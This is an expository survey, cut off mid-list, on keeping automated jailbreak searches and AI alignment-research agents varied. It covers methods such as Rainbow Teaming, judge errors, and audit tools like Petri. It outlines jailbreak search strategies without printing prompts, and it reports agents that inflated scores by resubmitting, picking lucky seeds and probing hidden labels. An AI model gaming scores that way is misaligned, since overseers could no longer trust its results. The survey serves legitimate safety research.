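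*PIPETTE* (2026) also describes how attackers can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. Its remedy is to keep a running record of known strategies and reward attacks that the record doesn't cover. This record resembles an archive, which other researchers had already brought to red-teaming.

### Rainbow Teaming

Quality-diversity red-teaming began with Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). They adapted MAP-Elites to a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats five steps:

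1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt for the new risk category, then rewrite the result for the new style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to that of its parent.
4. Send it to the target model.
5. Have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep the prompt with the more unsafe response.

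Because the search chooses the cell in advance, it never has to classify a finished prompt, which is the step where the sycophancy archive lost a good hypothesis. But the style label then records the style the software specified, which may differ from what the model wrote. The judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one because many prompts would get the top score on a fixed scale, leaving no way to choose between them.

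After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. More usefully, the search beat two simpler versions of itself, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only rewrote prompts within their own cells.

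The search did better than the from-scratch version at red-teaming, although similar direct requests did about as well as the search at writing poems. Attacks that work on one topic probably transfer to others better than good lines of poetry do. The search also did better in a harmless test of finding trivia questions that a model gets wrong. In that test, it filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% from scratch, and its average quality score was 0.91, compared with 0.79.

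Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 runs, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with only slight losses on tests of general ability. But when they ran a new search against the trained model, 39% of the resulting prompts worked. The 39% figure is the better guide to safety because the new search could adapt to the trained model, while the prompts in the first test came from the same set of searches against the original model.

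### More prompts per cell, and several trained attackers

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that passes a threshold instead of one per cell. A judge scores each prompt by the probability that the response is unsafe, so the software can evaluate many prompts at once. After 1,000 iterations, the archive held about 10,400 prompts for Ministral 8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

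RainbowPlus had much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming. With one set of starting prompts, 71% of its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B worked, compared with 36% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 83% and 6%. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but the amount of computing wasn't fixed, and on Gemma 2 RainbowPlus took an average of 8.4 hours while Rainbow Teaming took 1.2. RainbowPlus was faster on Llama 3.1, however, so extra computing can't explain the whole difference.

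The variety of prompts hardly differed between the two methods. Dang and colleagues measured it by word overlap, using the best prompt from each cell, and both methods scored about 0.84 on most models. A hundred times as many prompts may therefore include few additional kinds of attack.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine the grid with reinforcement learning. They train four small attackers, each responsible for some of the 11 attack styles across 14 risk categories. In each training step, the software names a cell and the attacker earns

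P(right category) × P(right style) × harmfulness,

where judge models estimate all three. An archive stores good attacks from each cell for reuse in training. The table shows results against Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five runs, with the same number of evaluations for each method. The last column divides the QD score by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled | QD score | Average score in filled cells |
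|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32 | 0.52 |
| One attacker, rewarded for harmfulness | 58% | 64 | 0.72 |
| One attacker, trained in proportion to reward | 74% | 80 | 0.70 |
| Four attackers, each told which cell to aim for | 96% | 102 | 0.69 |

The new method filled many more cells, but its attacks were no more harmful in the cells it filled. Part of its advantage came from naming the cell. Fine-tuning one attacker to write for a named cell, without reinforcement learning, raised coverage from 60% to 75%. Rainbow Teaming's low score also isn't a fair measure of that method, because it started from weaker prompts than the trained attackers.

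### Species instead of a grid

In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) let groups of prompts form during the search, whereas a grid needs categories chosen beforehand. The software measures the distance between prompts, weighting their embeddings 70% and the kinds of toxicity in the responses 30%. A new prompt joins a group, or species, if it is close enough to that species' best member. Each species can hold up to 25 prompts, and the software stops breeding from any species that hasn't improved for seven generations. Prompts that don't fit any species go into a reserve pool, where they can start new ones.

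Over five runs of 50 generations, the search with species reached a maximum toxicity score of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species, and its prompts covered more topics. Most of the benefit was in the highest-scoring prompts, since the 95th percentile was about 0.30 for both searches. The experiment did not include a comparison with a grid-based search.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), a larger follow-up, compared four ways of grouping prompts into species. Two measured the distance between prompts using embeddings, and two used a model that judges whether each prompt implies the other. Each method either grouped prompts around a leader or linked them in chains, in which prompts A and C could share a species because both resembled B. Each method had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations.

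| How species form | Typical number of species | Typical score of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No species | – | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, in chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, in chains | 2 | 0.80 |

The number of species poorly predicted a version's score or the variety of its attacks. The version with two species tied for the highest score, but it put nearly all its grouped prompts into one species, and many of its best attacks were rewordings of a few starting prompts. The version that chained embeddings scored as well and spread its best species over many topics. Differences between the versions that used leaders and those that used chains could be due to chance. In every version, the best 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on, so species at most slowed the loss of variety.

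### Do different models have different weaknesses?

If models fail in different ways, a developer can't rely on attacks found against someone else's model. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Mitra (2026) ran the same search against four models. The search covered a grid of six strategies, six ways of encoding text and six ranges of prompt length. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to encoded text in hypothetical and multi-turn framings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was most vulnerable to encoded text in direct requests and multi-turn framings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous responses and never clearly complied. A small coding model without dedicated safety training complied with every strategy.

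The evidence for distinct profiles is thin. Each search tried at most 900 prompts, and the archives filled only 36 of 216 cells. The judge checked for stock refusal phrases and misjudged about 12% of 50 sampled responses. Every attack used the same generic placeholder request, so a response could count as a success without containing anything harmful. The experiments included no other search method for comparison.

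A stronger study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), ran three searches against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Each search tried about 10,000 prompts based on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and a language model judged the responses for both harmfulness and refusal.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
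| Original requests, harmful responses | 5% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Archive, harmful responses | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |
| Archive, any response except a refusal | 59% | 46% | 69% | 34% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation in every run. Only 1% to 8% of the attacks found against one generation worked on another, whereas attacks in Rainbow Teaming kept about half of their success rate on a new model, so how well attacks transfer probably depends on the models and the judge.

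Differences between risk categories are less reliable. In three searches against Gemma 4, the success rates for copyright were 3%, 69% and 3%. For cybercrime on Gemma 2, they were 11%, 81% and 50%. Because results can vary this much between searches of the same model, a single search of each of four models can't show which differences are due to the models.

### How judge errors inflate success

The Gemma figures also depend heavily on how success is defined. The first version of that paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made attacks look 2 to 3 times as successful as they were and transfer between generations look 6 to 16 times as high. Many of the extra successes were relevant but harmless responses.

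Even a judge that looks for harm makes mistakes. Mitra had a larger model check 46 responses that the usual judge had labelled harmful, and the larger model also labelled 34 of them (74%) harmful. These were among the highest-scoring responses, so the figure may not hold for the rest. In *Rainbow Teaming*, a judge counted 66 successes among 1,000 prompts aimed at specific harmful requests, but the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. The search still found more than the rival method under both judges, so a ranking of methods can be more reliable than the success rates. On cybersecurity prompts, the automatic judge reported 100% success against four models, while human experts reported 80% to 94%.

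Such errors build up in an archive of attacks, as they do in one of hypotheses. Suppose none of the attacks on a model work, but the judge wrongly labels 2% of its responses harmful. With 20 attempts per cell, as in 2,000 iterations on a 100-cell grid, the chance of at least one false success in a cell is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

The archive would show a 33% success rate against a model that had never failed. One remedy is to score the final prompts with a different judge. RainbowPlus used a small version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to guide the search and a larger version to score the results. On Llama 3.1, the larger version confirmed only 70% to 76% of the prompts that the smaller one had accepted. Two versions of the same classifier may also make the same mistakes, so this check is weaker than one by an unrelated judge or a human reader.

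Success rates also depend on how many attempts a method gets at each request. In a comparison using HarmBench, RainbowPlus was counted as succeeding on a request if any rewritten version of it worked. With ten versions that each had an independent 10% chance, it would succeed 65% of the time. RainbowPlus averaged 81% across 12 models, compared with 77% for the strongest alternative, but most of the alternatives' figures came from earlier papers. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two commercial models tested, RainbowPlus scored 6% and that alternative scored 21%.

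### Do different cells mean different weaknesses?

A search can fill every cell of its grid with versions of the same attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects near-copies, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells, and their measure of overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter prevents the most obvious copying, but it compares only the wording of a prompt and its parent, so it can miss the same trick in new words.

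The choice of axes can also make one weakness look like many. If a safety filter can't read encoded text, that single fault could fill dozens of cells in Mitra's first grid, across several encodings and six prompt lengths. For systems that use tools, *T-MAP* (2026) stores the sequence of actions that each prompt caused, along with the usual risk category and attack style. Comparing these sequences would at least show whether two attacks make the system do different things, though not why the attacks work.

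It is better to compare attacks by which repairs stop them, just as it is better to compare explanations of sycophancy by their mechanisms than by their wording. A developer could train each copy of a model to refuse attacks from a different cell, then test it on all the other cells. If fixing role play about fraud also stops role play about hacking, those cells probably share a weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues trained on all the cells together, so their results can't show which cells share a weakness.

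### Scoring a search on its own axes

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains its attackers to fill a grid and then ranks every method by how well it fills that grid. The two single-attacker methods it compares against weren't given target cells, so they were bound to look less diverse. When an unrelated model relabeled the attack styles, the paper's method still led, with a QD score of 96 compared with 72 for the best single attacker. This makes it unlikely that the attackers had only exploited how one judge labeled styles, but both judges used the same 11 styles.

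In the OpenAI results, rewarding novelty in style raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48, while overall diversity stayed about the same, at 0.15 and 0.14. A researcher who looked at only one of these measures could conclude that the change worked or that it did nothing, depending on which one they chose.

The fairest comparison would use categories that none of the methods had searched or trained on. *PIPETTE* comes close by measuring how well an attacker's strategies cover a separate collection of attacks. This coverage stopped improving during training for the reinforcement-learning methods it studied, even though those methods were rewarded for diversity.

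## Two studies of AI agents doing alignment research

A candidate in alignment research can be a whole training method, rather than a single prompt as in red-teaming. A language-model agent can now propose the method, write the code, run the experiment and analyse the results by itself. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested teams of these agents, and their results on variety seem to conflict. In the April study, a team whose members started in different directions did much better than one whose members all started from the same prompt. In the August study, there was no visible connection between how broadly a team explored and how well it did.

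### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The problem in the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

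The score was "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which the research group EleutherAI writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

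Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had separate workspaces but posted findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code.

The researchers ran one directed team and one undirected team. Each directed agent's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague place to start. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, one prompt recommended interpretability tools and another suggested reweighting the training data. The undirected agents got no such suggestions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score, but the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.7.

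To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering, and computed the entropy of the mix across all the agents working at a given moment. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The instructions themselves caused part of that difference, because an agent told to think about reweighting data will tend to produce ideas in the data-weighting family. The result is still informative, because the directed agents stayed spread out even though they could all read about each other's successes.

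The evidence that variety helped is therefore the gap in final scores between a single pair of teams. Nine agents that share a forum aren't nine independent trials, because one agent's lucky discovery can raise the whole team's score.

The 0.97 is also probably inflated. Agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Agents also learned to work out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but ordinary repeated submissions also inflate a score. Both teams had the same opportunities to do this, so it distorts the comparison with people more than the comparison between teams.

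### Methods that did not transfer

The agents' best method worked on two other datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the failure is only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The tested method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between two responses. On production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The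 researchers suspect they could have elicited them better, for example by letting the model reason before choosing.

These failures suggest that variety is useful in a way the score doesn't measure. The agents found quite different methods that worked, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One looked for a "truth direction" in the strong model's hidden states, another selected examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, and a third trained first on the labels that the teacher was most sure of. If a developer keeps several of these methods, at least one is more likely to keep working after a change of model or dataset than if all the candidates refine the same idea.

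### How much to leave to the agents

The study's development notes describe other ways of organizing the work, including one in which Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance and the agents carried them out. That setup did much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, after the agents had committed to them.

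The same thing could happen with the sycophancy question. If human raters are the proposed cause in 80% of a pool of hypotheses, a researcher who draws nine at random for nine agents will have about seven agents investigating the raters. Assigning vague directions chosen by people avoids this and leaves each agent free to change its plan after a bad result.

Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow. Without one, they tested an uncertain assumption with small experiments before starting a full training run.

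Wen and colleagues recommend that future work improve agents like these rather than evolutionary search with fixed selection rules. They accept that such a search can maintain variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions, but object that it uses no information about an idea except its score. If a method gets a negative PGR because its gradients exploded during training, the search might abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent could read the training logs, fix the settings and try again.

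*CORAL* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should decide what evidence to inspect, when to test and what to remember, because those choices are often part of the problem. *AgentDiscover* (2026) also lets an agent run the whole search and uses an outside verifier to score the results. *SwarmResearch* (2026) likewise contrasts open-ended coding agents with systems that confine a model to one step of a fixed pipeline.

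The objection is a good one for training methods, which often fail for reasons that show up in the logs. It is weaker against quality-diversity search than against plain evolution, because with an archive one failed run wouldn't end a direction, although the search would still have no information about why the run failed. The evidence is also limited, since the researchers say they did not validate these lessons at full scale.

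Their main experiment also gives some support for imposing structure. The agents converged when left to themselves, but assigned directions kept them apart, much as separate islands do in an evolutionary search. Cai and colleagues similarly had to interrupt their agents to get them out of idea basins. Directing where agents search seems to help, while prescribing how they work seems to hurt. *AgenticEvolve* combines this structure with autonomy by giving each island to a persistent agent, which runs its own experiments between official evaluations.

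### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model out of the behaviour. They had up to 48 hours, and each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code before it ran.

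For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of those shares, which makes it hard to score well by improving on only one benchmark. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps scores about 25%, and a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero.

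The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. Searching directly on a production model therefore worked better than the attempt in April to transfer a finished method to one.

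The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of repeated testing. The agents' ideas weren't obviously more original. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

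### What 98% agreement leaves out

The agents converged on similar methods for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the techniques that dominate the published literature.

But the 98% figure does not show choices that mattered a great deal. The researchers repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on the training objective. In every version below, the agents could use the model's own answers as training data.

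| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that pulls the model's output probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

The winner of the unrestricted search used activation steering to shift the teacher copy's internal states away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match that copy. Each row is a single run, but a nearly sixfold difference is large. So a team that looks uniform when a judge labels its broad technique can still be exploring important alternatives within that technique.

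### Breadth and performance

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. They sorted the agents' methods for each failure into seven to ten families taken from the literature on that failure, then computed the entropy of the families over a sliding window of 41 methods. On average, the entropy stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly while the score kept improving. For a failure with eight families, half the maximum is 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally common families.

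This is a weak test of whether variety helps. The score was each run's best result so far, which can never fall, so any run with steady or shrinking variety would show the same pattern, even if every improvement had depended on variety. A better test would compare a broader team with a narrower one on the same failure. The ten main runs don't allow that comparison, because each worked on a different failure with its own benchmarks.

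The highest and lowest results hint at the opposite conclusion. According to Anthropic, the gains ranged from 26% of the gap on sycophancy, where nearly every method used the same technique, to 96% on reward hacking, one of only three failures on which the agents kept exploring different families to the end. Two cases are weak evidence, and the sycophancy benchmarks may have been harder.

A controlled experiment on jailbreaks is more useful. The researchers compared seven teams that received no human idea, seven whose five agents all received the same human idea, and seven whose agents each received a different one. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

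The five different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits (equivalent to about 3.7 families), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) for a shared idea. The extra variety was gone after roughly 20 methods. Later in the run, entropy settled around 0.4 bits (about 1.3 families), whether or not a team had received human ideas. The brief increase in variety at the start didn't help. No team had lasting variety, so the experiment can't show whether that would have helped.

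The researchers also compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, across seven failures. The two groups performed similarly, which is decent evidence that the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point. The comparison didn't test variety within a team.

### A judge that demands novelty

Chen and colleagues also tried to force the search away from familiar methods. In two extra runs, an agent could train a model only after a judge with web search had rated its method above 60 out of 100 for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

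| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty score of the usual winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty score of the winner with the judge | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with the judge | Better than usual | About the same |
| Safety in independent audits with the judge | Worse than usual | Much better than usual |

The audits used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation. On power seeking, models trained with the novel method were far safer than those trained with the usual one in conversations of every length. On sycophancy, they did better on the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, but in the audits they were barely safer than the untrained model.

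Some of the increase in novelty was inevitable, because a judge model selected the methods and judge models then rated them. The audit results could also be due to chance, since there was only one run per failure. They still suggest that agents can produce unusual methods that work, and that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that such a method works.

Novel proposals can also be too similar to one another. The judge compared each proposal with published work, so an agent could have passed with fifty versions of one unpublished idea. A researcher who rejects every familiar explanation of sycophancy could end up with many versions of one unfamiliar explanation. To keep the list varied, the judge would also have to compare each new hypothesis with those already accepted.

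### Why early gains prove little

The score, averaged over the ten main runs, reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search. Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive part of a run. The timing alone doesn't show that agents should explore for longer.

Even a search that never changes should make large gains early. Suppose a team draws 150 methods at random from one fixed pool, and their scores follow a bell curve centred on the untrained model's score. The best score is expected to be 2.14 standard deviations above the centre after 38 draws, about a quarter of the total, and 2.65 after all 150. The first quarter of the draws therefore produces 81% of the expected final gain, even though the variety of the pool stays the same throughout.

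This shows how little of the slowdown needs explaining, although it isn't a model of what the agents did, since real agents learn from their results. Progress also tends to slow in any project because the easiest improvements come first. And the agents may have narrowed their search because they had found something that worked, in which case success reduced variety, rather than reduced variety limiting success. Average variety fell only slightly during the runs, so it is unlikely to have caused such a sharp slowdown.

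To tell these explanations apart, researchers could let several teams search freely for the first quarter of the run, then copy each team's state. Both copies would get the same budget, but one would have to keep working in several families while the other concentrated on the leading one.

Later gains on the benchmarks may also improve safety less than they appear to. The researchers audited four deception methods from different points on the leaderboard, using a scale of 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. If moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top adds so little safety, a study that judges variety by its effect on the benchmark score could miss a benefit that the score doesn't measure.

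### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The April comparison and the August jailbreak experiment both gave agents different starting points, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | April | August, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a team | Nine, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Different starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human ideas |
| Literature review written for the whole team | None described | Yes |
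| Teams in each condition | 1 | 7 |
| Variety measured across | Agents at one moment | Eleven consecutive methods |
| How long the extra variety lasted | Throughout the period measured | About 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large | None detected |

The task is probably part of the explanation. In the April study, the published methods worked badly, so a team that settled on a familiar technique had chosen a poor one. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Jailbreaking has a large literature of methods to build on, so agents lose less by starting from those methods and refining them.

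The newer model might also need less help. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the August agents started with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization once it scored better, so they could abandon a method they favoured without being told to. Neither study ran both models on the same task, so the effect of the model is unknown.

The shared literature review could have made the agents' ideas either more or less varied. Before each August search, four agents surveyed general training methods, methods for the particular failure, its causes and recent related work, and the whole team could read the result. The review may have given them options that the undirected agents lacked in April. But it also gave every agent the same background reading, and in an experiment described earlier, adding papers to the prompt made research ideas less varied. In a test on sycophancy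 without internet access, one team closed 29.4% of the gap with the review and another closed 20.7% without it. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs differed by more than these two results did.

That spread is also a reason for caution about the April study, because nobody knows how much two identical teams would have differed. Still, a difference of about 0.3 in PGR looks too large to be due to chance.

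The two studies also measure entropy differently. The April study compares agents at one moment, so nine agents that each spent the whole run on a separate family would get the highest score possible for nine agents. A team that moved together from one family to the next would score zero, no matter how many families it visited. The August study measures entropy across consecutive methods from the whole team, so the same team would score above zero around each move.

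The studies probably disagree less than their summaries suggest. The April study tested variety that lasted, while the variety in the August study soon disappeared. The August agents were also explicitly allowed to drop their human idea if another mechanism clearly did better. The human ideas in that study were detailed proposals, so they resembled the specific ideas that did badly in the April study's development runs more than the vague directions that did well.

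Another experiment suggests that variety can help without raising the score that agents optimize. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit training code and keep the edits that improve a measured result. Over 500 rounds, the number of different kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%, although the edited lines of code stayed as varied as before. The researchers then favoured proposals for neglected kinds of change and rejected any that closely resembled recently accepted ones.

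Averaged over four tasks, these two changes preserved 98.6% of the usual gain in the optimized score, while the share of the gain that carried over to a test no part of the system had used rose from 41% to 67%. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 made little difference to a similar measure. The models were small and each condition had only three to five runs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The result would help explain the August study, where the benchmark score was the main measure of success, but not the April study, where the directed team did better on the score it was optimizing.

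### Errors that agents share

Both studies used a score to judge which methods were good, but much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating this kind of research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

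The argument starts from the purpose of the research, which is to estimate whether the next model is safe to use. Developers can't find out by deploying a dangerous model and watching what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how well those tests predict real-world behaviour. People are systematically bad at some of these judgments, and training agents on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

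A second problem arises even if every piece of research is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten depend on the same assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper's result is always reassuring if the model is safe, and reassuring half the time if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten results are reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher.

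Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they believed in a medium that carried light. They expect the problem to be worse with agents, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because they use benchmarks to decide whether a fix works. This protects against an agent misjudging its own method, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Agents that optimized a single benchmark often found methods that failed on related ones.

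By the same argument, assigned directions have limits, because they change which methods the agents try but not the beliefs the agents share. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, sorted the ideas into families, rated their novelty and conducted the audits. Suppose all these models fail to recognize excessive praise for a weak argument as sycophancy. Five agents could then propose five different mechanisms and test five repairs, and neither they nor the auditor would notice that the praise remained.

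Checks by people, or by other developers' models, would be more useful here than giving the same model a sixth direction, as long as the checkers don't make the same mistake. A high entropy score from a Claude judge is weak reassurance because the judge may make that mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues count judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that people find hard to supervise.

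## Finding failures that an evaluation would miss

A coverage figure means little without a definition of what is being covered. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that writes test scenarios for AI agents, and measures coverage as the share of tools that appear in at least one scenario. The scenarios used every tool in six collections of 14 to 56 tools, and 56% of the tools in a collection of 64. Full tool coverage is weak evidence that the tests would catch an agent's failures, because an agent could use every tool and still break a rule that no scenario tested.

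An evaluation can miss a failure in three ways. It may not include a scenario in which the failure occurs. It may include one, but the model may fail so rarely that the failure doesn't appear in a few responses. Or the failure may occur during the evaluation and go unnoticed, because nobody has thought of that type of failure and so the judge isn't looking for it.

Suppose a model gives in to false claims in 10 out of 25 kinds of situation, and does so half the time in each of those ten. A generator writes 1,000 tests, 200 for each of only five kinds, three of which are among the ten. A researcher writes 50 tests, two for each of the 25 kinds.

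| | 1,000 generated tests | 50 chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that accept a false claim | about 300 | about 10 |
| Failing situations found, out of ten | 3 | 7 or 8 |

The set of 1,000 tests finds 30 times as many bad responses as the set of 50 and fewer than half as many weaknesses. But if the model failed only 1% of the time in those situations, the 1,000 tests would find an average of 2.6 failing situations and the 50 tests only 0.2, so finding rare failures takes repetition as well as variety.

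In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with a flight-booking assistant that had 20 rules to follow. They trained small auditor models to play customers and get the assistant to break its rules, then counted the rules it broke at least once in 50 conversations. One auditor caused 1,914 violations per 100 conversations and got the assistant to break 11 rules, while another caused only 836 per 100 but got it to break 12. A fixed script got it to break one rule, but with an expert's notes on what triggers each rule, the script matched the trained auditors' coverage with fewer violations.

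The judge model flagged some of those violations by mistake. On the four rules that required a model's judgment, it agreed with human annotators in only 40% of 208 cases. When the researchers rescored everything with fixed checks, the best coverage fell from 60% to 55%, but the ranking of methods didn't change.

A rule may also go unbroken because the tests never reached it. More than 90% of the assistant's tool calls were searches, and it hardly ever booked anything. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the assistant never tried to book them, so nobody learned whether it would have enforced the passenger limit.

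### How Petri and Bloom write scenarios

Chen and colleagues checked their trained models with Petri, an auditing tool that starts each scenario from a seed instruction describing the kind of situation to create. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor model can normally roll back the conversation and try another approach.

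People supply much of the variety. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. The developers spend most of their time brainstorming, partly from real incidents and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, drop those that seem redundant or unclear, and revise the rest after reading the resulting conversations. Anthropic doesn't report how much the seeds differ, so the 70 new ones could cover anywhere from a few new kinds of failure to dozens.

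A good seed can still produce a poor test. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them. Some measured rates of misbehaviour fell as a result, but this is weak evidence that the models would behave well if they noticed the opportunity. The auditor's context also affects the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving a Petri auditor an external codebase sometimes reduced the amount of misbehaviour it elicited.

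Bloom, another Anthropic tool, writes many scenarios about one behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and any example conversations, and works out what to measure.
2. It writes detailed scenarios, including the user, the setting and the target model's instructions.
3. Another model acts out each scenario, playing the user and any tools.
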